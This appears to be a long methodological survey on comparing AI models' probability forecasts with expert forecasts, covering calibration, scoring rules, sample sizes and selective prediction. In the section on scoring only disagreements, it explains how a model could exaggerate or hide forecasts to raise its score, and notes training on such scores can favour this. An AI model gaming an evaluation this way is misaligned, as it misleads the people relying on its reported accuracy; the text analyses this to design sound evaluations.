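| | User's confidence is low | User's confidence is high |
|---|---|---|
| AI says 60% | 80% | 40% |
| AI says 40% | 10% | 70% |

The AI is calibrated, since the rows average 60% and 40%. The user's confidence is also informative, since the columns average 45% and 55%. If a user should act when a claim is more likely true than false, the best policy is to act only in the 80% and 70% cells, which is right 75% of the time. But under this policy a confident user has to act when the AI's forecast is 40% and refrain when it is 60%. Users who never become less willing to act as the numbers rise can be right at most 70% of the time.

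Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence human-aligned if raising both the AI's and the human's confidence never lowers the chance that the claim is true, apart from a small permitted error. They prove that some policy of the natural kind is then nearly optimal. Human-aligned calibration adds ordinary calibration to this requirement. It is weaker than cross-calibration because it restricts only the order of the true probabilities within the table, not their exact values.

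Multicalibration on the user's own confidence levels guarantees it. In practice, users state their confidence first, and the system then applies a separate correction for each level, so the number it shows already reflects the user's opinion. In the example, the AI would show 80%, 40%, 10% or 70%, depending on the cell.

Existing data from four tasks gave the theory some support. Participants judged the period of a painting, whether an online comment was sarcastic, the city in a photograph or a person's income. Seeing the AI's confidence improved their judgements on all four tasks, but they did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. The four tasks can differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez treat this result with caution.

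*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's, and could then change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, because for every probability of red it stated, one pile had a higher share of red cards and another had a lower share, by the same amount.

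Three groups had the same AI but saw different samples of cards. One group saw a fair sample. Another saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number. The least aligned group saw a sample biased the other way, with too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's number implied. In that group, the chance of red could fall by as much as 20 points when both the participant's and the AI's confidence rose, compared with 6 points in the group with fair samples.

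When participants' first guess was not the better colour, those in the two better-aligned groups finally chose the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third group. The AI's numbers were equally well calibrated in all three groups, so ordinary calibration cannot explain the difference. But changing the cards also changed what the participants knew, which may have contributed to it.

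A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison with the least aligned group. Its members saw cards biased in the same way, but the researchers recalibrated the AI for each level of user confidence, using data from 302 other participants. The largest violation of alignment fell from 20 points to 12. The share of final guesses for the better colour rose by only about 2 points, and the evidence for this rise was strong only in rounds where participants had started with the better colour. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer recalibration, which they did not test.

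The best probability to show may also depend on whether the user is trying to learn. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised with an AI that was about 94% accurate and later took a test without it. The researchers displayed the AI's probabilities in three ways and concluded that the display best calibrated to the model is not necessarily the best for teaching people to judge their own confidence.

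### Principles of deference in philosophy

In *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1988), the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that a source is an expert for a person if the person would give a claim probability p on learning that the source does. This condition has the same form as ordinary calibration, E[o | p] = p, but uses the person's own probabilities instead of observed frequencies.

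Someone who knows that the model gives 80% and the panel gives 30% has to apply the principle to both numbers together, which gives the condition for cross-calibration. They can regard the model and the panel each as an expert before hearing from either, but after hearing both forecasts they cannot adopt both, for the same reason that two cross-calibrated forecasters cannot keep disagreeing.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga says that when someone knows something their adviser doesn't, treating the adviser as a guru means adopting the probability the adviser would give if told it. So if a model hasn't seen the experts' 30%, the relevant probability is the one it would give after seeing it. A record of the model's original forecasts, even a cross-calibrated one, doesn't establish that it would respond correctly to the experts' forecast. The test is whether the forecasts it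 revises after seeing theirs are calibrated.

Elga also argues that people who learn that an adviser disagrees with them should give themselves the same probability of being right that they would have given beforehand for a disagreement of that kind. For a model, the corresponding evidence is how often it was right in similar past disagreements, which is its calibration on a disagreement set.

This leaves open which disagreements count as similar. Roth and colleagues illustrate this general difficulty, the reference class problem, with Alice, whose chance of dying within a year depends on whether we compare her with people of the same age, blood pressure or occupation. We could likewise group a disputed medical claim with all disputes between this model and doctors, or only with those about the same disease. Elga warns against judging an adviser by assuming that one's own answers were right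 and counting how often the adviser differed, because people who did so would conclude that they were better than the adviser without independent evidence.

*Deference Done Better*, by Kevin Dorst and co-authors, proposes a less exact principle than Gaifman's. For a single claim, it requires that, for every t, the person's probability be at least t given that the source's is at least t, and likewise for "at most t". Their full principle, Total Trust, extends this to the source's estimates of any quantity. They prove that Total Trust is equivalent to the decision-based definition of deference given earlier.

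The difference from cross-calibration appears when a model is underconfident. Suppose 90% of claims come true when the model's forecast is 80% and the experts' is 30%. The model fails the cross-calibration test on those claims, but someone who switches from the experts' 30% to the model's 80% never makes worse yes-or-no decisions about them, and makes better ones whenever the threshold for acting lies between 30% and 80%. If only 60% of the claims come true, switching does harm at some thresholds, as in the Murphy diagram for the running example.

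## How to score the questions on which model and expert disagree

As before, let p be the model's probability for a claim, q the experts' and o the outcome. Subtracting the experts' Brier score from the model's gives

$$(p-o)^2-(q-o)^2=(p-q)(p+q-2o)$$

A negative result favours the model. The factor p − q is zero where the two sources agree, so only the claims on which they disagree affect which source scores better.

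If a share r of the claims with these two forecasts come true, the average difference is

$$2(p-q)\left(\frac{p+q}{2}-r\right)$$

The model therefore scores better whenever r is closer to its forecast than to the experts'. If the model forecasts 80% and the experts forecast 30%, the midpoint is 55%, so the model led when 60% of the claims came true, by 0.05. If 50% come true, the experts lead by 0.05.

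Large disagreements count much more than small ones. If the model's probability p is exactly right, its expected lead over an expert who gives probability q is (p − q)², so one 50-point disagreement matters as much as 25 disagreements of 10 points. The result of a comparison over thousands of questions may therefore depend mostly on a few dozen of them.

### How the scoring rule can decide the winner

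Suppose a model gives 99% to a group of claims, the experts give 50%, and 80% of the claims come true.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Model (99%) | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| Experts (50%) | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The model wins on the Brier score because 80% is above the midpoint of 74.5%. The log score has a different break-even point:

$$r^*=\frac{\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}{\operatorname{logit}(p)-\operatorname{logit}(q)}$$

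In this example the log score breaks even at 85%, so the two rules produce different winners whenever the true frequency is between 74.5% and 85%. The choice of rule matters most when one source is nearly certain. For 80% against 30%, it hardly matters, because the log score breaks even at 56% instead of 55%.

Each verdict is right for some decisions. Someone who should act only if the probability exceeds a threshold between 50% and 80% does better with the model's 99%, while someone whose threshold is between 80% and 99% does better with the experts' 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends the Murphy diagram, which shows such splits, but points out that it doesn't reveal what is wrong with the losing forecasts, so the evaluator also needs a reliability diagram. An evaluator who can't say which decisions the forecasts will serve should commit, before seeing the outcomes,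 to publishing both scores.

### The log difference as a Bayes factor

Kavaler and Smorodinsky's rating is based on a ratio whose logarithm is the difference in total log scores. This ratio is a Bayes factor, which Dawid and Musio (2014) describe as a way of comparing statistical models. It is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another, in this case the hypothesis that the model's probabilities are the true ones against the hypothesis that the experts' are.

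In the example where the model assigns 99% to each claim and the expert assigns 50%, each claim that comes true multiplies the odds in the model's favour by 0.99/0.50, or 1.98. Each claim that turns out false multiplies them by 0.01/0.50, or 0.02. With four true claims and one false one, the odds fall to 0.31 of what they were. Even with five true claims and one false one, the odds end up lower than they started.

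By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if one of the two hypotheses is exactly right, no test can separate them better than one based on their likelihood ratio. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the lemma to explain why the ordinary log score did so well in its simulations.

Usually neither hypothesis is right. Suppose the model gives each of 100 claims an 80% probability, the experts give each 30%, and 60 come true. The Bayes factor favours the model over the experts by about 6,200 to 1, but it favours a flat forecast of 60% over the model by about 35,000 to 1. A large Bayes factor, like Kavaler and Smorodinsky's rating, is therefore a reason to prefer the model to the experts, but not to adopt its 80%.

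### Why scoring only the disagreements distorts forecasts

Agreements add nothing to the lead, but scoring only the disagreements is a problem because the model's own forecast helps determine which claims are included. For example, if a disagreement means a gap of more than 20 points and the experts give a claim 30%, the claim is included only if the model gives it less than 10% or more than 50%.

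If the evaluator adds up the model's lead over the set, exaggerating a forecast can raise the model's expected total. Suppose the expert's forecast is 30% and the model's evidence supports 45%. A forecast of 45% adds nothing to the total, because a 15-point gap is too small for the question to be in the set. A forecast of just over 50% brings the question into the set, with an expected lead of about 0.02. Exaggerating can raise the expected total in this way whenever the honest gap is between 10 and 20 points.

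If the evaluator averages the lead instead, a model can sometimes raise its score by hiding a disagreement. A model whose evidence supports 55% can expect a lead of 0.06 on the claim. If its average lead on other disputed claims is 0.12, an honest forecast will probably lower the average, while stating 50% keeps the claim out of the average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove more generally that forecasters who can skip questions and are judged on their average lead over the crowd should skip any question on which they expect a smaller lead than usual, even if they know the true probability. For example, if the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, the expected lead is only 0.0025. The incentive to skip disappears if the platform adds up the leads instead of averaging them.

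This can happen without the model planning it, because training on such a score, or using it to choose among versions of a model, favours whatever forecasts score well.

The remedy is to have both sides answer every question and score the difference over all of them. If the experts made their forecasts without regard to the model's, the model can't influence their score, as Sempere and Lawsen point out for the crowd's score. Subtracting that score therefore leaves a proper score proper, and the honest forecast is still the best one. Including the questions on which the two sides agree does little harm, because they add almost nothing to the difference and almost no noise.

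The condition on the experts' number matters because without it, a model can sometimes increase its expected lead by misstating its forecast. Suppose the experts see the model's forecast and move halfway towards it before the evaluator records theirs. If the model's evidence supports 80% and the experts start at 30%, the model gets its best expected lead by stating 63%, because stating 80% would improve the experts' forecast too much. Sempere and Lawsen describe a cruder version, in which a forecaster opens many puppet accounts and makes bad forecasts with them to improve their main account's standing relative to the crowd.

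Rewarding only the winner also distorts forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it forecast honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of its forecasts. Distorting a single forecast helped much less once there were about ten questions. A developer has a similar incentive to distort a model's forecasts if the model will replace the experts only if it beats them on a short test.

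Platforms often average a forecaster's score over the time a question was open, which can also distort forecasts on questions that stay open for months. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event that has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks and no chance of happening later. If it happens, the question closes at once, and the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year, and those two weeks make up only a twenty-sixth of the score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% for the first two weeks. Weighting each day equally, whenever the question closes, removes this incentive.

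An evaluator can still publish the result on the disagreement set separately, provided nobody trains or ranks models on it. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, show that their statistical methods remain valid on a subset of the forecasts if the subset is chosen before the outcomes are known. A disagreement set defined by the recorded forecasts and a threshold chosen in advance meets this requirement.

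### Why outcomes must never choose the set

People often judge forecasters only after something dramatic has happened. If they look only at disasters that occurred, the forecaster who always predicts disaster will look best. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They cite the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the scientists were not acquitted until 2015.

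They demonstrate it with a simulated quantity and three forecasters. One makes perfect use of a signal about the quantity, one always gives its long-run distribution, and an "extremist" shifts the first one's forecast far upward. The table shows the forecasters' average continuous ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for quantities, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
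|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The same thing happens with yes-or-no claims. In the running example, where the model gives 80% and the experts give 30%, the model scores 0.04 on the claims that came true and the experts score 0.49. On the claims that didn't, the model scores 0.64 and the experts 0.09. A collection of cases in which the AI predicted an event and the experts didn't contains only claims that came true, so it would make the model look far better than the experts even if most of its contrarian forecasts had failed.

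Weighting some outcomes more heavily has a similar but milder effect. If an evaluator counts true claims five times as heavily as false ones, a forecaster who believes a claim is 30% likely gets the best expected score by stating 68%.

Outcomes can also affect which questions get scored, even if nobody intends it. A question such as "Will the government file a lawsuit by 2030?" can resolve "yes" tomorrow but can't resolve "no" until 2030. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster who admitted to exploiting this because they expected a "yes" to earn points soon and didn't care about a "no" years later. An evaluator who scores only the questions resolved so far will find too many "yes" outcomes, and should wait until every question in a batch has reached its closing date. Medical screening has a related problem, since doctors may never learn the outcome for patients nobody followed up.

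Evaluators can safely select claims by the forecasts. A perfect forecaster remains calibrated on the claims it rates above 90%, but not on the claims that came true. If a model is overconfident on a disagreement set chosen by the forecasts, the overconfidence is a real property of the model. An evaluator who cares mainly about rare disasters can also put more weight on low decision thresholds, and the score will remain proper.

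It is less clear whether such weighting makes a comparison more sensitive. Lerch and colleagues found little or no benefit when they simulated forecasts of quantities. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that proper weighting helps when a forecaster is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere, because an unweighted score mixes the two.

### How far past outcomes say to move

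A score difference says which source to prefer, but a user who wants to defer partially needs to know how far to move. The evaluator can estimate this by fitting a logistic regression, which predicts the outcomes from both forecasts in log odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}\,P(o=1)=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(p)+c\,\operatorname{logit}(q)$$

The fitted coefficients a, b and c show how to combine the two forecasts. The table applies four possible fits to a claim that the model puts at 80% and the experts at 30%.

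| a | b | c | Combined probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% | Adopt the model's forecast |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30% | Keep the experts' forecast |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 57% | Move halfway in log odds |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 63% | Add both, as independent evidence from even odds |

When a is zero and b and c add up to 1, the user should move a fraction b of the way from the experts' log odds to the model's. If b and c add up to more than 1, the combined forecast should be more extreme than a weighted average, because the model and the experts either have separate evidence or are too cautious. In *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a system that forecasts with language models, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that such models hedge towards 50%. Multiplying the log odds of the system's forecasts by about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67%, improved its Brier score.

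If the coefficient c is clearly above zero, it also shows that the experts' forecast contains information the model's lacks, and that the model isn't cross-calibrated. This test needs far fewer claims than the pairwise check that Strähl and Ziegel simulated.

A simpler regression uses the probabilities themselves and makes the weights add up to 1. The weight w on the model that gives the best Brier score is

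$$w=\frac{\sum (p-q)(o-q)}{\sum (p-q)^2}$$

In the running example, w is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.25 = 0.6, the three-fifths found earlier. The weight also links partial deference to the head-to-head comparison, because the model's total Brier score minus the experts' equals (1 − 2w) times the sum of the squared gaps. The model beats the experts whenever w is above one half, but adopting its forecasts outright requires w to be 1. If w is 0.3, the model scores worse than the experts, but its forecasts still deserve some weight. Alur and colleagues found a weight of about a third for their system against the prices in busy prediction markets.

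Only claims on which the model and the experts disagree help estimate w, since a claim with p = q adds nothing to either sum. If the model was given the experts' number and its forecasts stayed close to it, the estimate will be very uncertain. The weights are also averages across claims, so a model that deserves a weight of 0.9 on economics and 0.1 on medicine might get 0.5 overall, which suits neither. As with recalibration, the evaluator should fit the weights on one set of claims and test them on another.

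### How many disagreements are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models, and it works equally well for a model and a panel of experts. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), the number is about 7.85 times the variance of the score difference, divided by the square of the average difference.

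Suppose the model gives 70%, the experts give 30%, and 60% of the claims come true. The Brier difference is −0.4 for each true claim and +0.4 for each false one. Its average is −0.08 and its variance is 0.1536, so

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times 0.1536}{0.08^2}\approx 190$$

If the model and the expert disagree like this on one question in ten and agree on the rest, the evaluator needs about 1,900 questions to find 190 disagreements.

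The size of the gap cancels out of the formula. With m as the midpoint, it reduces to

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,r(1-r)}{(r-m)^2}$$

What matters is how far the true frequency lies from the midpoint:

| Model | Experts | Share that come true | Disagreements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 42 |
| 70% | 30% | 65% | 80 |
| 70% | 30% | 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 30% | 55% | 780 |
| 80% | 30% | 60% | 750 |

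The running example in the last row is a hard case because 60% is only five points from the midpoint. An evaluator with 100 such disagreements would probably find no significant difference, but that wouldn't show that the two sources are equally good.

Miller advises evaluators to calculate the standard error from the difference in scores on each question. He says this improves precision without more questions, because two models usually do badly on the same ones. On a set of disagreements, the scores can instead move in opposite directions. When the model's forecast is 70% and the experts' is 30%, either outcome gives one a good score and the other a bad one. Combining their separate standard errors as if the scores were independent would then understate the uncertainty, and 95 disagreements would seem to be enough when 190 are needed. Miller's method is still the right one because it avoids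 this error.

Averaging several of the model's answers to each question doesn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the outcomes, and each question has only one outcome.

### Related questions and repeated tests

The figure of 190 holds only if the disagreements are independent. Ten questions about the same election are not independent, because one surprise can settle them all. If disagreements come in groups of five and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs three times as many questions, about 570 on 114 separate events.

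Miller calculated standard errors on existing tests with and without allowing for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. It corrects for this by resampling whole questions, keeping all the versions of a question together.

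Forecasting tests often repeat a question on several dates. Alur and colleagues built a set of 1,610 questions by asking about each of 322 market events at five times. For a comparison with the market, these questions provide closer to 322 pieces of evidence than 1,610, and even fewer if several events had a common cause.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they look significant makes false findings more likely. Choe and Ramdas developed intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results. They used them to compare probabilities published by the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The interval settled in favour of the betting odds only after about 10,000 games.

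Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, measure evidence with e-values, which allow a test to be stopped at any time. If the hypothesis being tested is true, the running e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. One example is the Bayes factor for the model over the experts, which tests the hypothesis that the experts' probabilities are exactly right. Choe and Ramdas object that Henzi and Ziegel test whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every point in time. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point, but a user usually wants to know which is better on average.

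Testing many models or subjects creates the same danger. If a model is no better than the experts in any of ten subjects, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant difference. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore corrects for all the comparisons an evaluator could make, including those left out of the write-up. One method it offers, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. It ranks the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest.

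Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, applied this correction to 527 forecasters from ForecastBench, comparing each with the market prices it had been shown. Before the correction, two beat the market: an AI system called Cassi (p = 0.004) and the median of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (p = 0.017). After the correction, none did. Cassi's result would have remained significant only if at least 43 forecasters had p-values of 0.004 or lower.

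Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction, because other people had named both forecasters before the analysis. Naming a hypothesis in advance is generally a good defence, but it is weaker for Cassi. The organisers had singled out Cassi for its high rank on the same leaderboard, so the data had already helped to choose it.

### When the experts are nearly certain

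Cases where the model disagrees with confident experts need to be scored separately. Suppose experts give a kind of accident a 2% chance, a model gives it 22%, and it happens 10% of the time. The experts get the better Brier score because 10% is below 12%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, but the model gets the better log score because 10% is above the rate of about 9% at which the log scores would be equal. Detecting the Brier difference would take nearly 1,800 such disagreements. Pooling them with cases in which the experts say 50% could hide both results.

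Dominus found that the average forecaster compared best with the market where the price was near 50%, and worst where it was near 0% or 100%. Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. A change in the mix of questions alone could therefore make a model look better or worse on an overall average. An evaluator should choose a few bands of expert confidence in advance and report results for each, which requires enough disagreements in every band.

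### When a consensus states no probability

A medical guideline or scientific consensus is often a statement that a treatment doesn't work, with no probability attached. Reading this as 0% is unfair under the log score, because a single exception would make the penalty infinite. The best solution is to ask the experts for a probability before the outcomes are known. Failing that, an evaluator can use the share of similar statements from an earlier period that later proved wrong. Estimating this share from the claims being tested would give the experts an unfair advantage, because it would set their average probability to the correct value.

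If neither is possible, the evaluator can work out which assumed probabilities would change the result. On the Brier score, the consensus wins if its assumed probability is closer to the true frequency than the model's is. Suppose a consensus rejects 100 claims, the model gives each of them 40%, and 15 turn out to be true. The consensus wins at any assumed probability below 40%, so the exact value doesn't matter. If 25 turn out to be true, the consensus wins at an assumed probability of 15% but loses at 5%, so the evaluator can't pick a winner without knowing how sure the experts were.

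The regression doesn't require anyone to guess a probability for the expert consensus. An evaluator can replace the experts' log odds with a variable that is 1 if the consensus accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it. The coefficient on that variable then shows how far the consensus should shift the model's log odds. This works only if the record includes both claims the consensus accepted and claims it rejected.

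## Selective prediction: relying on a model only when it is confident

In selective prediction, a user accepts a model's answer only when the model's confidence passes a threshold. A hospital, for example, could give every other case to a doctor. The share of questions that the model answers is its coverage. For a yes-or-no claim, the model's answer is the side it gives the higher probability, and its confidence is that probability, so a 10% forecast counts as a "no" with 90% confidence.

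### How to build a risk–coverage curve

To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and, for each cut-off, plots the share of answers kept (the coverage) on the horizontal axis and the error rate among them (the selective risk) on the vertical axis.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its fourth and ninth most confident answers are wrong. Keeping only the top three answers gives 30% coverage and no errors. Adding the fourth raises coverage to 40% and the error rate to 25%. The error rate then falls to 12.5% at 80% coverage and ends at 20% when all ten answers are kept. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that other losses can replace the error rate, which helps when, for example, a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

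The usual summary is the area under the curve, or AURC, which is the average selective risk over all cut-offs. With N answers,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the top } k}{k}$$

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that this average gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. An error at rank 1 counts in every term of the sum, including the early terms, where it is divided by a small k. With 1,000 answers, it adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error at rank 500.

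They propose dividing by the total number of questions instead of the number answered:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the top } k}{N}$$

This is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, whose height is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. An error at rank 1 now counts only twice as much as one at rank 500. Each of the invented systems below answers 20 questions. The ranking column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

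| Ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | Ranking | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| 10 and 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 9, 10 and 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.083 |

The third system is less accurate than the first and ranks its answers slightly worse, yet its AURC is better. The AUGRC correctly places the first system ahead of the third.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six sets of images, and switching from the AURC to the AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. In one case, the AURC favoured the method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking because the other method had made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Similarly, when experts' answers are used for scoring, the AURC could heavily penalise a model that confidently and correctly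 contradicts a mistaken expert.

A user who has already chosen a threshold needs neither area. The error rate at that threshold is the relevant figure.

### Why a miscalibrated model can have a perfect curve

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving them all, or squeezing them into the range from 98% to 99%, leaves it unchanged. Consider two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly:

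| | Stated confidence | Brier score | Error rate at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 0.192 | 0% |
| Model Y | Always 80% | 0.160 | 20% |

X has a perfect curve because it gives all 80 of its right answers before it makes any errors. But it is badly miscalibrated, because every answer it rates at 98% is wrong. Y is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to keep.

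For the same reason, recalibration usually does little to improve the curve. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far a model falls short of the perfect curve for its accuracy. They find that rescaling all the confidences together, a standard correction, improves calibration but not the ranking. Closing the gap requires a method that can reorder the answers, for instance by using more features of each question.

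The curve therefore shows the error rate a user would face at each level of coverage, which a Brier score can't provide. It is also stricter than the Brier score's resolution term. Reversing X's confidences would leave that term unchanged but put all 20 errors first, giving X the worst possible curve. But the curve doesn't show whether answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time, so it can't justify adopting the model's probability. It also doesn't show what happens to the questions the model doesn't answer.

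### Chow's rule

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, abstaining costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p)L. Answering is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L < c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

Under Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow studied in 1957 and 1970, a model should abstain when the expected harm from answering exceeds the harm from abstaining. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral to a specialist, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. For a yes-or-no claim, it should label the claim true if the probability that it is true is 90% or higher, label it false if that probability is 10% or lower, and abstain in between. If abstaining is at least half as bad as an error,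 the model should always answer, because its confidence in the likelier answer is never below 50%.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. The rule would fail badly with Model X, because all of its wrong answers pass the 90% threshold. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the model's probabilities only have to be on the correct side of the threshold, so the rule requires less than full calibration.

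A user with a record of past answers can also find the right cut-off without trusting the model's stated confidence. The user lowers the cut-off until the error rate among the *newly admitted* answers reaches c/L. The average error rate among all the answers kept is the wrong guide, because it can stay below c/L even when the error rate among the newly admitted answers is above it. Suppose c/L is 10%, the 500 most confident answers are wrong 4% of the time, and the next 100 are wrong 15% of the time. Admitting those 100 raises the average error rate to only about 6%, but it would have been better to refer them.

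### How well language models' confidence works as a filter

Selective prediction works only if a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Confidence Bench*, it did so much better for some models than for others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each model three times on 200 questions, split equally among spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts the model had no way to know. Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for the best Brier score, used the whole range of confidence and was right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and these numbers had little relation to whether it was right, so discarding answers below a confidence threshold would remove few of its errors.

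Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also matters. On the unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but guessed right far more often. This hurts their calibration but would do little harm under a 90% threshold, because the system should refer such questions anyway. Flash-Lite's overconfidence on spatial puzzles and book quotations is much more dangerous, because it lets wrong answers pass the threshold.

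GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. At high effort it was 0.121, which is too close to the standard score to rank the two. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence by making models and people decide when to answer. Each of its 243 quiz questions is a series of clues that become easier, and either team can interrupt at any point. Waiting brings more clues but gives the other team a chance to answer first. In one example from the paper, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so a team with nothing to gain by waiting should answer whenever it is more than one-third confident.

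Seventeen teams of experienced players competed against one another and against GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. Sung and colleagues conclude that people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated. For most of each question, the weaker three-quarters of the teams were less likely than the best models to know the answer, but they typically had a better balance of right to wrong answers when they interrupted. The top quarter of teams did better on both measures.

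In a separate survey of 15 players, people were usually more than 50% likely to interrupt when their current guess was right, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were also more likely than most players to interrupt with a wrong guess. One player said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it.

The contest favoured the humans in one respect. The question writers could see an older model's guesses as they worked, and the researchers encouraged them to include clues that led it to give wrong answers with high confidence. The models' decisions to interrupt also depended on thresholds that the researchers had set using ordinary quiz questions. The results show that accuracy and skill at deciding when to answer do not always go together, but they provide little evidence about today's models.

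### When confident answers contradict experts

A model can pass all of these tests and still be unreliable when it confidently contradicts experts. Suppose an evaluator takes a model's 500 most confident answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and compares them with the experts' answers:

| | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with experts | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| Model contradicts experts | 20 | 5 | 25% |
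| All | 500 | 480 | 96% |

The curve shows only the last row, an error rate of 4%. The model would be wrong three times in four if it overruled experts at this level of confidence, but a user who saw only the curve might reasonably conclude that it can overrule them. With only twenty cases, the 95% interval for the 25% accuracy runs from about 9% to 49%, but even the upper end is far below the 96% accuracy implied by the curve.

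The experts were right on the other 15 disputed questions, so they made 10 errors on the 500 questions and the model made 20. Replacing the experts with the model on the questions where it is most confident would double the number of errors.

### A separate curve for disagreements

The remedy is to draw a second curve for the disagreement set alone, again sorting the claims by the model's confidence. Both curves should use the same confidence cut-offs, because a cut-off that keeps half of all answers may keep only a fifth of the disputed ones. The table extends the example to 1,000 questions, 100 of them disputed.

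| Answers kept | Accuracy on all of them | Disputed answers kept | Accuracy on disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 50% |
| 750 | 93% | 50 | 40% |
| 500 | 96% | 20 | 25% |

Raising the confidence threshold makes the model look better overall but worsens its record against the experts. None of these thresholds would justify overruling the experts. It would be sensible to accept the confident answers on which the model and the experts agree and send the disputed ones to a third judge.

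Curves can diverge like this in real data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) plots separate curves for different groups of cases in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer questions. But for a model judging hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell steadily as the confidence threshold rose. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next worst.

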